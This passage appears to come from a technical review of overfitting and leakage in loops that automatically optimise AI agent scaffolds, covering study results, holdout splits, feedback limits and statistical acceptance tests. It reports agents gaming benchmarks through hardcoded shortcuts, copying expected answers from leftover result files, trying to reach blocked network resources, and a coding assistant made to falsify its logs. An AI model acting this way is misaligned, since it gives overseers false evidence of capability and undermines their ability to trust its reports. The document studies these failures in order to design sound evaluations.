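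In these results, the agent tunes its scaffold to one game and is scored on that same game. The purpose is a close fit to that game, and the researchers did not look for a scaffold that would carry over to others. Edits from this kind of single-task revision would cause problems if a loop kept them for general use, as an example from Terminal-Bench shows. One task is to count the tokens in a certain dataset. After a wrong answer, the revising agent wrote facts about that dataset's columns directly into the prompt, and the next attempt passed. The researchers found that most edits were memorised fixes of this kind, while a core of hard tasks stayed unsolved.

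### Two rounds of optimisation

Developers usually optimise an agent more than once, because new failures keep appearing. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether the gains from one round of optimisation survive when new tasks appear and a second round begins. All three work for RELAI, whose optimiser, RELAI-VCL, was one of those they compared.

The researchers took 22 tasks labelled hard from Terminal-Bench 2.0. In the first phase, each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the same GPT-5.5 agent on 12 of the tasks, each with a 15-minute time limit. They then scored the result on those 12 tasks and on the 10 new ones with a 30-minute limit. In the second phase, each optimiser had another 200 attempts and could work on all 22 tasks.

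The three optimisers differ in what they change. GEPA has a model analyse transcripts and rewrite the prompt. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL can change the prompt or the code, and it rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

The published results are percentages, but the table gives counts because they show the scale more clearly when each task had only two scored attempts. The column for new tasks is the number of successes on all 22 tasks minus the number on the first 12.

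| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one (24 attempts) | 10 new tasks, after round one (20 attempts) | All 22 tasks, after round one (44 attempts) | All 22 tasks, after round two (44 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 15 (62.5%) | 10 (50%) | 25 (56.8%) | 25 (56.8%) |
| GEPA | 17 (70.8%) | 7 (35%) | 24 (54.5%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 (66.6%) | 14 (70%) | 30 (68.2%) | 26 (59.1%) |
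| RELAI-VCL | 19 (79.2%) | 13 (65%) | 32 (72.7%) | 34 (77.3%) |

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi stress that GEPA's agent improved on the tasks it had trained on but scored below the unoptimised agent on the full 22, with 54.5% against 56.8%. That difference is one attempt out of 44. The drop on the new tasks alone was larger, from ten successes to seven, but the standard error of such a difference is about 15 percentage points, as large as the drop. The new tasks also have longer time limits, so they are not a fresh sample from the same population, and a drop could reflect a change in the kind of task as well as overfitting.

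GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its score. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. The text added in the first round consisted of lessons filed under the names of particular tasks. Such advice can help little with other tasks, and a developer can spot it by reading the prompt. Meta-Harness made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished. These repairs produced the smallest gain on the first 12 tasks, but Meta-Harness had the most successes on the new ones.

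Only RELAI-VCL showed signs of compounding gains, doing better on new tasks and then improving again in the second round. The second improvement was two more successful attempts out of 44, on tasks that the optimiser had just been working on. The researchers present the link between rejecting regressions and lasting gains as an interpretation that fits their data, and so few attempts cannot support a stronger claim.

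### Taking a gain apart

A test on fresh tasks reveals how much of a gain survives but not what produced it. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide a gain into three parts by building two extra scaffolds. One is the original scaffold with as much computation per task as the evolved one uses, for example several attempts and a majority vote. The other is the evolved scaffold with its shortcuts disabled. An analysis agent searches the code and prompts for shortcuts, meaning anything that exploits a pattern peculiar to the benchmark, and a person reviews its findings. If *S* is the score on the tasks used in the search, the parts are:

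- Extra computation = *S*(original, extra computation) − *S*(original)
- Overfitting = *S*(evolved) − *S*(evolved, shortcuts disabled)
- Remainder = *S*(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − *S*(original, extra computation)

The parts add up to the whole gain. The analysis can miss shortcuts, so the overfitting figure is a lower bound and the remainder is an upper bound on real improvement.

Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of search method, model and benchmark, 21 of which had statistically significant gains. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The average conceals a sharp divide between the four benchmarks, which appears when their 21 results are grouped:

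| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulator) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

Nearly all the detected overfitting comes from LiveMath and ALFWorld, and both have a flaw that a search can find. In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 questions used in the search offer the answer that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven, and that answer is always right. All three search methods found this pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the phrase and picks that option without calling the model, while the other two methods added a rule about it to the agent's instructions. In ALFWorld,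 Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program for the smallest model that lists where objects usually are and how to heat, cool or clean them. The program solved every game in the search set without calling the model.

These shortcuts also work on new tasks from the same benchmark. The telltale LiveMath option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always correct. With the smallest model, the evolved scaffold answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71. The ALFWorld program solved 93.3% of the held-out games because the simulator's rules are the same in every game. These gains are not scaffold overfitting, since they carry over to new tasks from the same population. The problem is that the benchmark differs from the work it is meant to represent. A sealed audit set drawn from LiveMath would therefore confirm the gain, and someone would have to read the scaffold or test it on other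 mathematics questions to learn how much it helps outside the benchmark.

On SWE-bench Verified, the analysis found no shortcuts for two of the models and assigned 100% of the gain to the remainder, yet both evolved scaffolds did worse than the originals on 50 held-out tasks. On the 48 search tasks, they had gained 8.3 and 12.5 percentage points, or four and six tasks. Each was the highest-scoring scaffold in its search, and a significance test that compares only the winner with the original doesn't account for that selection. These gains may be due to luck, in which case there would be no suspicious code for an analyst to disable.

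Excluding ALFWorld, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than the gain on the search set in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in 8. In four settings, the evolved scaffold did worse than the original. Ding and colleagues also tried the usual remedy, choosing the scaffold by its score on a separate validation set. Across 16 settings with Meta-Harness, this improved the held-out result in 10 and worsened it in 6. The average improvement was 8.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.8 on LiveMath. The LiveMath validation questions contain the same tell-tale option, so validation cannot detect a scaffold that relies on it.

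### Gains that survived on fresh tasks

Other experiments in 2026 found improvements that did carry over. Wang, Wang and colleagues evolved 16 agents, one for each combination of four search methods, two starting scaffolds and two benchmarks (97 banking tasks and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2). They withheld the test tasks from the search and ran every task eight times. The success rate on the test tasks rose for 10 of the 16 agents.

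If evolution made no difference, 10 or more rises out of 16 would occur about 23% of the time, so the total is weak evidence on its own. The split by method is more informative. Seven of the eight agents produced by AHE and HyperAgents, which concentrate on how the agent is built, improved, compared with three of the eight produced by GEPA and A-Evolve, which turn feedback into reusable lessons. Seven or more out of eight would improve by chance about 4% of the time, though the true figure is higher because several agents share a starting scaffold and its measured score. AHE also produced the flat result on 34 tasks. Here it raised the success rate on the whole of Terminal-Bench 2, training tasks included, by 4.4 points with one starting scaffold and 2.1 with the other. The 34-task test could not rule out gains of that size.

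*HarnessBank* (2026) reports the strongest positive results. It evolved scaffolds on six benchmarks, chose a winner for each from the training results, and scored that winner once on tasks not used in the search. All six gains were statistically significant, and the clearest was measured on 168 tasks. Each test scored only one scaffold, so picking the best of many cannot have inflated the test results. The gain on new tasks was between 65% and 148% of the gain in training. Dividing one noisy estimate by another can easily produce a figure above 100%, so such a figure does not show that a scaffold works better on new tasks than on old ones. The paper bases its conclusions on the gains themselves. Its method would not detect a flaw shared by the training and test tasks, such as the one in LiveMath.

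Ursekar and colleagues scored agents on the test set only before and after each of their 105 runs. On three tool-use benchmarks, the best set-ups improved on the starting agent by 8% to 9% on average, while scores on two reasoning benchmarks stayed almost the same. The tool-use figure is slightly too high because it describes the best of five set-ups. On the tool-use tasks, the best version usually appeared in the first half of a run, so later rounds would have added more chances to overfit than real progress. *HarnessOpt-Bench*, which also withheld its test tasks during the search, likewise found that gains varied substantially between tasks across 111 scored runs.

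### Old benchmarks and short descriptions

The first evidence that reusing a test set does little harm came from conventional machine learning. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been reusing for years. According to Bertran and colleagues, accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but models that had improved on the old test set largely kept their advantage. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test images, those advantages should have disappeared, so the fall in accuracy probably had another cause. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the Kaggle meta-analysis, published the same year, by comparing the public leaderboards with final rankings on separate data.

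Bertran and colleagues offer the explanation that successful strategies are compressible. A researcher may look at thousands of scores but often keeps only a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a learning rate. Such a list can hold little information about the quirks of a test set. They tested this explanation on eight machine-learning tasks, ranging from census data to language modelling, by limiting the flow of information in two places.

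The first experiment limited the search's output to a short prompt, from which a fresh agent rebuilt the model. With 32-token prompts, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 points where a search had set a new record. One language-modelling strategy with about 30 special settings still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8. Fresh agents given an empty prompt only matched the original search's first attempt, which indicates that the prompts contributed to the results.

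In the second experiment, the agent received one bit of feedback instead of a score, telling it only whether its latest model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, the resulting models matched or slightly outperformed those from searches with full scores on unseen data. On the five classification tasks, validation accuracy differed from accuracy on unseen data by at most 1.9 points. An agent choosing between broadly different strategies apparently needs to know which is better but gains little from exact scores.

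The explanation would be uninformative if every strategy passed, so the researchers also provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the score. For five of the eight tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, and for two they added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation data, which led to the 38 overfitted checkpoints out of 102.

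Fresh agents then tried to reproduce each checkpoint from a prompt of at most 128 tokens. The test flagged a checkpoint if its validation result was more than 5% better than the copy's. It flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. These figures are impressive, but training on the answers is the crudest form of overfitting and therefore an easy case. The 102 checkpoints also come from only eight tasks, so they are not independent trials.

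Nobody in these experiments applied the test to a scaffold, but Mender's developers could describe the evolved scaffold in a few dozen words, have a fresh agent rebuild it from the original without seeing any results, and compare the rebuilt and evolved scaffolds on the selection set. The rebuilt scaffold would keep the rule about running the project's tests but lose a hundred lines of notes on particular bugs. However, the LiveMath shortcut would also pass, as would a line about date formats that helps in only two projects, because each is short enough to fit in the description. A short description also guarantees little on a small benchmark. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula that Bertran and colleagues prove for a 32-token prompt gives a margin of about 20 points for 5,000 examples and well over 100 points for 89 tasks.

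### Why the results differ

Dataset size explains a good part of the contrast. The ordinary searches by Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, while the scaffold studies used between a dozen and about a hundred tasks. If a search tries 50 candidates that all have a true success rate of 50% and independent errors, the best one will on average score about 1.6 points too high on 5,000 examples and about 12 points too high on 89 tasks.

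A small test set also makes overfitting hard to measure. If two scaffolds disagree on 13% of tasks, as Mender's did, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 6 points on 34 tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) splits its benchmark better, exposing 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to the search and keeping the other 450 for testing. At the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would be less than 2 points.

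The searches also differed in the feedback available to the agent. In the ordinary runs of Bertran and colleagues, the agent submitted a model and received a number or a single bit, whereas a scaffold's proposer usually reads whole transcripts. The stress test suggests that this greater access matters. In three of its eight tasks, the validation set kept its full size and clean labels, but the agents still trained on the validation examples once they could open them. Their instructions had also changed, so the experiment does not separate the effect of access from the effect of being told to win at all costs.

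Exposure to task-specific detail does harm only if the search can store that detail. A machine-learning model has to learn from its training data, and a choice of learning rate cannot store the answer to a validation question. A prompt can store such answers word for word, and control code can even replace the model. GEPA stored lessons on named tasks, while Meta-Harness, which had access to the code, made general repairs in the same study. Limiting a search to one kind of edit therefore does not by itself protect against overfitting. SkillOpt, one of the methods that Ding and colleagues tested, can edit only a document of instructions, but it still found the LiveMath shortcut. A gain on another benchmark is harder to get this way, so *RRSI* tests for it.

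Agents are also noisier than the systems in the older studies. A trained image classifier normally gives the same answer each time for the same image, whereas an agent may fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. This noise creates false gains by adding to the winning candidate's luck, and it can also hide a real gain in a test with few runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that all 16 of their evolved agents solved some tasks that the original never solved in eight attempts, and never solved others that the original had solved. Part of this turnover would occur without any change to the scaffold, since an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in eight attempts only 57% of the time. Developers can measure the effect of noise in their own loop by entering an exact copy of the incumbent as a candidate and seeing how much it appears to gain.

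## Dividing the tasks and limiting feedback

Developers have the most control over scaffold overfitting before the first round, when they decide which tasks the loop may learn from and how much it may learn from each. These decisions are hard to correct later, because developers cannot remove a transcript's influence from edits that were based on it.

### Splitting by group

The first step is to define the population of tasks. "Bugs in Python projects" is too vague for Mender, because it leaves open whether users will bring new bugs from the benchmark's projects or bugs from projects the agent has never seen. For a claim about unseen projects, each project's reports must all go into the same set. For a claim about new bugs in familiar projects, a project's reports can go into different sets as long as near-duplicates stay together. Mender's developers split their 300 reports at random, which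 can support only a claim about familiar projects.

Training and held-out sets can overlap even when they have no rows in common. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* describes audio data in which each row was a pair of performances, so the same performance could appear in a training pair and, with a different partner, in a held-out pair. Agent logs have the same problem when they contain several runs of each task and are split by run. *GRADE* (2026), which represents agent runs as graphs, compared splits by run with splits by task. When whole tasks were held out, one reported gain was no longer established and another shrank to about 60% of its size.

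*Gym-Anything* (2026), a collection of software tasks for agents, keeps near-duplicates in the same set by linking every pair of tasks that are too similar. If task A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into the same set, even if A and C look unrelated. About 94% of the resulting groups contained a single task, so the rule did little to restrict how the tasks could be divided. Duplicates can also appear under different names, so *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, first maps the names of mirrored code repositories back to the originals.

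Any filtering of tasks should come before the split or apply equally to every set. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench into 39 for development and 50 for testing, then removed 12 development tasks that no model had solved in six runs. This left no unsolved tasks in the development set, while 30% of the test tasks were unsolved. If a scaffold added 10 points on solvable tasks and nothing on the others, it would gain 10 points on the development set and 7 on the test set, and the difference would look like overfitting.

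The developers should then fix the split with a rule that leaves them no choices. *ThunderSync* sorts its groups by a hash, a scrambled number computed from each group's name, and takes the first ones for development. *EMMA* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, generates its split once and stores a fingerprint of it. The loading program will not run if the split doesn't match the fingerprint.

### Keeping the audit tasks out of reach

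Telling agents not to look at the audit tasks is weak protection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on prompt-improvement loops, describes agents that found old result files in their working directory and copied the expected answers from them. They scored 100% on 47 contract-analysis cases. Without file access and with the old results deleted, the same agent scored 68.1%. The cheating was discovered because the agents had "passed" a malformed case whose expected answer no honest analysis would give. Wahi now plants such cases to detect cheating.

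Blocking one copy of the material may leave others accessible. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that a list of forbidden files had no effect when the agent ran with permission checks switched off. When one copy of the code was restricted, the agent could still reach other local copies and public websites. After the researchers blocked network access, agents working on 26 of 86 tasks still tried to contact public code-hosting sites, 425 times in all. It is unclear whether any of those requests would have found a solution.

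The safest arrangement is a separate evaluation service that holds the tasks, runs the scaffold and returns only the permitted feedback. Bertran and colleagues set up their experiments this way, with no validation examples in the agent's workspace. Caches, summaries and thresholds derived from audit tasks need the same protection as the tasks.

Audit results must also stay out of the proposer's saved notes. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), such notes are designed to carry over into later runs with new models or benchmarks, so one leaked result could affect all of those runs.

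### How many tasks each set needs

The audit set has to be large enough to detect the gain that the developers hope to show. If two scaffolds disagree on a fraction *d* of tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain *g* with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the set needs roughly

*n* = 6.2*d* / *g*²

tasks. With disagreement on 13% of tasks, as in Mender's first round, that means about 80 tasks for a gain of 10 points, 320 for 5 points and 2,000 for 2 points. Developers can estimate *d* by running two early scaffolds on the evolve set.

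The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same source often are not. One of the development sets in *ThunderSync* has 2,387 tasks from seven groups. If an edit tends to help or hurt a whole group at once, the set may be little more informative than seven independent observations. Adding tasks from new sources is therefore better than adding more from the same ones.

Token use is another reason to make the audit set large. On Wahi's 100-case suite, one evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000. Selection tasks must be run in every round, so Mender's 100 selection tasks require at least 4,000 attempts over 40 rounds. Each audit task needs only two attempts, one with the original scaffold and one with the final scaffold.

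Ursekar and colleagues divided one benchmark into 59 training, 60 validation and 486 test tasks, so that the first two sets were small enough to evaluate repeatedly and the test set was large enough that chance would not dominate the result. For another benchmark, they kept 100 tasks for testing and considered the remaining 98 too few to divide into training and validation sets. So they chose the best version by its training score and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

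Mender's developers could move 60 of their 300 reports from the other two sets to the audit set. With 160 audit tasks instead of 100, the smallest gain they could reliably detect would fall from about 9 points to 7. However, scores on the selection set would be noisier, which would make false promotions more likely during the run.

### A gain of two cases

The holdout in Wahi's largest suite is too small to establish much. The suite has 100 contract-editing cases, 81 for training and 19 held out, with about the same share of initially failing cases in each part. The models that diagnosed failures and wrote edits saw only training cases, and the controlling program read only the overall pass rate on the held-out ones. After optimisation, the pass rate had risen by 11.1 points on the training cases and by 10.5 points on the held-out cases, where the rise amounts to a net gain of two cases.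 Wahi argues that such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, and calls this the only result in the work that supports a claim of generalisation.

Nine cases out of 81 are 11.1%, and two out of 19 are 10.5%, so the held-out gain is a net change of two cases. At best, two cases went from fail to pass and none went the other way. If the edits made no real difference, two changed cases would both be improvements 25% of the time. With four changed cases, at least three would be improvements 31% of the time.

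The match between the two percentages adds little evidence. On 19 cases, a gain can only be a multiple of 5.3 points, and 10.5 is the multiple closest to 11.1. The held-out gain was only two cases, so one fewer would have halved it. Wahi notes that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moves the result by up to one case, and claims no statistical significance for any of the results.

The result slightly favours generalisation. If the old and new prompts disagree on 13% of cases, a net gain of exactly two cases is about 2.5 times as likely with a true gain of 11 points as with no true gain. But it would also be unsurprising with a true gain of 25 points. The holdout can usefully rule out a collapse on unseen cases, but Wahi's claim needs stronger evidence. By the formula above, the test would have needed nearly 70 held-out cases to have a good chance of detecting an 11-point gain.

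Wahi keeps no holdout for suites with fewer than 20 cases, which applies to seven of the ten suites. This is reasonable when cases are scarce, because a holdout would leave the loop with a fifth fewer examples without proving that the new prompt is better. A fifth of 19 cases is about four, and even if the old prompt failed all four and the new one passed them all, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 16. But the same argument applies just above the cut-off, because a suite of 20 cases also gets a holdout of only four.

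Without a holdout, Wahi relies on mechanical checks and on an LLM that reviews whether each edit looks general. That reviewer is a poor substitute for a test, since it approved six edits that lowered the training pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. Developers with so few cases can use them all for improvement, but they should describe the result as a gain on those cases and wait for new cases before claiming more.

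### From full transcripts to a single bit

The next decision is what the evaluation service may return after each test. The table lists the options for a selection set of 100 tasks, from most to least informative.

| Feedback | What the proposer loses | What the holdout gains |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Nothing | Nothing: an edit can contain answers copied from the tasks |
| Written summaries | Details that link a failure to its cause | Less text to copy, though a summary can still reveal an answer |
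| Pass or fail for each task | Any explanation of the failures | Hidden task content, though edits can still target single tasks |
| Exact total score | Which tasks failed | 101 possible replies instead of about 10³⁰ |
| Score rounded to 5 points | Small gains and losses | 21 possible replies |
| New score only after a clear improvement | The scores of rejected candidates | The same reply in most rounds |
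| Keep or reject | The size of each gain | Two possible replies |

Withholding transcripts can make the search much less effective. In *Meta-Harness*, which introduced the optimiser of that name, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) varied what the proposer could read while it built scaffolds for text classification. Median accuracy was 50.0% with full transcripts and 34.6% with only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the scores raised the median only to 34.9% and lowered the best result from 41.3% to 38.7%. Summaries therefore seem a poor compromise, since they can leak task content without helping the proposer much.

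This is consistent with the experiments in which one-bit feedback worked as well as full scores, because those agents had unrestricted access to separate training data. A scaffold loop can do the same by giving the proposer full transcripts from the evolve set but only a keep-or-reject decision from the selection set. Sun and colleagues do this in REUSE. Their program also computes a lower bound on the total improvement so far, but shows it only to auditors, not to the proposer.

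### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, but it also suits a loop in which an incumbent defends its place. The organiser chooses a step size, for example 5 points, and then handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden tasks.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step size and publish it as the new best.
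3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again, whatever the submission scored.

The contestant can't tell whether a failed submission missed by one task or by 50. This stops the majority-vote attack, which depends on knowing which random lists scored slightly above average. The published score can also rise only a limited number of times, at most about 20 with steps of 5 points, so relatively few sequences of replies are possible. Blum and Hardt count these sequences in the same way as the feedback histories in the earlier calculation.

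They prove that after *k* submissions scored on *n* tasks, however the contestant chose the submissions, the published score is within an error of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the best true score so far. The number of submissions has little effect on this error, but halving it takes about eight times as many tasks. With 40 submissions and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 18 points for 5,000 tasks, even with the best choice of step size. For 100 tasks the margin is about 70 points, which is too wide to be a useful guarantee.

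In practice the Ladder performs better than its proof guarantees. Blum and Hardt tested a version without a fixed step size, in which a submission has to beat the best score by more than one standard error of the difference. Under attack with 4,000 labels, the published score rose no further than chance would explain for the best of that many random lists. In the real Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so honest contestants lost little.

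This version has no proof behind it, and its threshold of one standard error is low. Mender's first candidate won nine of 13 discordant tasks, for a gain of 5 points. One standard error is 3.6 points, so the candidate would pass, as would about 13% of worthless edits with the same number of discordant tasks. The Ladder limits how much information leaks from a selection set, but developers still need a stricter rule for deciding which edits to keep.

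### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues take a different approach with an algorithm called Thresholdout. It lets an analyst study one dataset freely and use a second only to check whether the findings hold up. For Mender, the first would be the evolve set and the second the holdout. The developers choose a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget for the number of times the algorithm may report a discrepancy. For each scaffold, the algorithm then does the following:

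1. It computes the scaffold's score on both sets.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the difference between the two scores with the result.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, it returns the evolve score. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is above it, the algorithm returns the holdout score with some noise added, deducts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
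5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Without the noise, an analyst could learn the results of single holdout tasks by submitting slightly different scaffolds until one just crossed the threshold. With the noise, changing the result of any one task barely changes the probability of each reply, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues prove that an analyst whose access is limited in this way is very unlikely to find a pattern that holds only for the holdout tasks.

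The number of queries Thresholdout answers accurately can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of discrepancies stays below roughly the square of that size. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues) compares it with an ordinary holdout on random data, with 10,000 examples in each set. The analyst chose up to 500 of 10,000 meaningless attributes by checking them against both sets. The ordinary holdout then reported over 63% accuracy, although the true figure was 50%. Thresholdout's answers stayed within about 4 points of the truth. In a second experiment, the analyst could still find informative attributes when using Thresholdout.

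That experiment used less noise than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, answering 40 queries to within 10 points with 95% confidence would take about 1.2 million tasks, even with a budget of one discrepancy. Chance differences between small sets are a more basic problem. A scaffold's scores on two random sets of 100 tasks can easily differ by 7 points, so even without overfitting, the difference would exceed a 4-point threshold more than half the time and use up Mender's budget within a few rounds. For most agent benchmarks, a single keep-or-reject bit is simpler and wastes less.

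### Keeping a query ledger

A limit on feedback means little unless someone can check that the loop kept to it. For this, developers need a query ledger, a record of every result that left the evaluation service. Mender's might contain these entries:

| Date | Who saw what | Scaffold | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The proposer: "keep", from the selection set | Version 12 | Version 12 became the incumbent |
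| 9 March | A developer: four selection transcripts, while investigating a crash | Version 15 | The developer raised the time limit for builds |
| 2 April | The whole team: both audit scores | Version 41 | Two days later, a developer rewrote the prompt to raise the score |

The last column matters most, and people tend to leave it out. The entry for 9 March means that a calculation based only on keep-or-reject bits no longer covers this run. The entry for 2 April doesn't affect the audit of version 41, which was finished before anyone saw the scores, but it means the same tasks can't be used to confirm version 42.

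The ledger should also include failed runs. In the FORALL-LEAN-AGENT evaluation, a spending limit and an expired credential caused whole batches of tasks to be recorded as failures even though the agent had never called the model. It is reasonable to rerun such tasks, but if developers look for technical faults only after a disappointing score, the reruns will favour the scaffold they prefer.

The software being tested should not write its own ledger. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks. Thirteen kept no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, and the other three kept only logs written by the framework itself. The researchers then made one coding assistant falsify its log in 28 runs, half by omitting the model's reply and half by inventing a sentence. A chain of hashes, meant to reveal later changes, did not help because the entries were false from the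 start. The researchers could detect the gaps only by comparing the log with a second record kept outside the assistant.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes an audit procedure for AI research agents in which an independent authority holds the sealed test and registers the records before the run begins. Registering the records in advance can expose runs that someone started but never reported. A small team could approximate this arrangement by having a colleague outside the project run the evaluation service.

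### When a set is spent

A set becomes development data for a scaffold as soon as one of its results influences a choice about that scaffold, including a choice to exclude some tasks. Developers can check for this by asking whether they would have done anything differently if the result had been different. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* recommends treating the set as development data when the answer is unclear.

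As with the recording used to tune a recogniser, whether tasks count as held out depends on the claim being tested, because tasks can be independent of one scaffold but not another. Mender's used audit tasks would still be a fair sample for another team's agent that had inherited nothing from Mender. Such independence is hard to establish when agents share memories or published scaffolds, which is another reason to keep the ledger.

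Once an audit set is spent, the proposer can read its transcripts, and the set can serve as an evolve set for the next run. Its tasks can also be used as regression tests, which check that a new edit hasn't broken something that used to work, or to measure how much an unchanged scaffold's score varies between runs.

### Fresh tasks or old ones

Replacing the tasks removes adaptive dependence completely, but a fixed collection soon runs out. To add a task, someone has to find a new bug report, write hidden tests for it and check that a correct fix passes them. If Mender's developers can prepare 25 tasks a month, a new set of 100 takes four months.

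New tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones. In the Kaggle contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the leading entries did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Random splits of the private data produced differences at least as large, and the leading entries tended to rise or fall together. The public set probably happened to contain more hard examples. A drop from 68% on Mender's old tasks to 61% on new ones would therefore be weak evidence of overfitting. The developers have to run the original scaffold on the new tasks as well, then compare Mender's gain over it on the old tasks with its gain on the new ones.

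Tasks collected later can also differ systematically from earlier ones, for example because projects have moved to a new version of Python. Even a fair comparison on the new tasks then measures something slightly different. This is an advantage if users' work has changed in the same way, but the developers should report that the task population has changed.

A mix of reuse and replacement makes sense for most teams. They can reuse one selection set throughout a run, returning only keep-or-reject decisions, and replace it before the next run or after a number of queries fixed in advance. Bug reports that arrive during the run can go straight into the next audit set without taking data away from the loop, which never had them. Sun and colleagues name periodically refreshed sets as a possible extension of REUSE, so its current guarantee covers only a set that stays fixed for the whole run.

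## Deciding which changes to keep

Most loops keep a candidate if its score on the selection set rose. This usual rule accepts a single extra solved task as evidence, so it also keeps many edits that do nothing. If two equally good scaffolds disagree on eight tasks, for example, the candidate wins more of them than the incumbent 36% of the time. (The incumbent comes out ahead just as often, and the other 27% are ties, which the rule rejects.)

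*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports the same rate in tests of ten acceptance rules for loops that edit an agent's instructions. With 40 tasks per decision, the usual rule kept 36% of edits that changed nothing. It also kept 96% of edits that truly raised the success rate by 7.5 points, while a significance test at the 5% level kept only 8% of them. A stricter rule prevents false promotions but misses more real improvements.

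### The sign test

The sign test uses only the discordant tasks. Let *M* be their number and *n*₊ the number that the candidate wins. For a worthless edit, the chance of a result at least this good is

*p* = P(at least *n*₊ heads in *M* fair coin flips).

The developers keep the candidate if *p* is below a limit such as 5%. The calculation is exact, so it works for sets of any size. Mender's candidate won nine of 13 discordant tasks, so *p* = 13% and it fails the test. Ten wins out of 13 would have passed. Five wins without a loss would also have passed, because that happens by luck once in 32 tries.

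This is why the test missed so many real improvements in the experiments by So and colleagues. On 40 tasks, 7.5 points is a net gain of three tasks, and even three wins without a loss happen by luck one time in eight, which is above the 5% limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 20%, the test accepted 54% of these improvements, but also 17% of a group of nearly neutral edits.

The sample size for the test is the number of tasks, not the number of runs. If Mender's developers run each task four times, they can't treat the four results as independent, because the agent is likely to pass an easy task all four times. They should average the results for each task and use a test for scores between 0 and 1, which Sun and colleagues also provide.

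### Betting on each task

Developers may want to stop early when a candidate is obviously better. With the ordinary sign test, checking *p* after every task and stopping as soon as it falls below 5% would produce far more than 5% false promotions. PACE, the acceptance test by ZayxShawn, allows this kind of checking because it treats the comparison as a betting game:

1. The test starts with a wealth of 1.
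2. On each discordant task, it bets half its current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
3. If the wealth reaches 20, the loop promotes the candidate and stops testing. If the tasks run out first, the incumbent stays.

A worthless edit is equally likely to win or lose, so the wealth is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5 and does not grow on average. Starting from 1, it therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, which limits the chance of a false promotion to 5%, whenever the test stops.

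Eight straight wins bring the wealth to 25.6, above the required 20, but seven bring it only to 17.1. Eleven wins and two losses are also enough, at 21.6. Ten wins and two losses end at 14.4, which is too little unless the wealth reached 20 earlier. Mender's nine wins and four losses end at 2.4.

Each loss takes about 1.7 wins to make up, so the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the discordant tasks. When two scaffolds disagree on 13% of tasks, this corresponds to a true gain of 3.4 points. The test will usually miss a smaller gain, however many tasks the developers add. Smaller bets would lower this threshold, but wealth would build up more slowly. Even if Mender's candidate does win nine in 13 discordant tasks, PACE would need about 44 discordant tasks on average, or 340 tasks in all.

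### PACE on small models

ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, in a loop that edited only their prompts. ZayxShawn used 40 problems to decide which changes to promote, and another 120 to check afterwards whether each promotion had been a real improvement.

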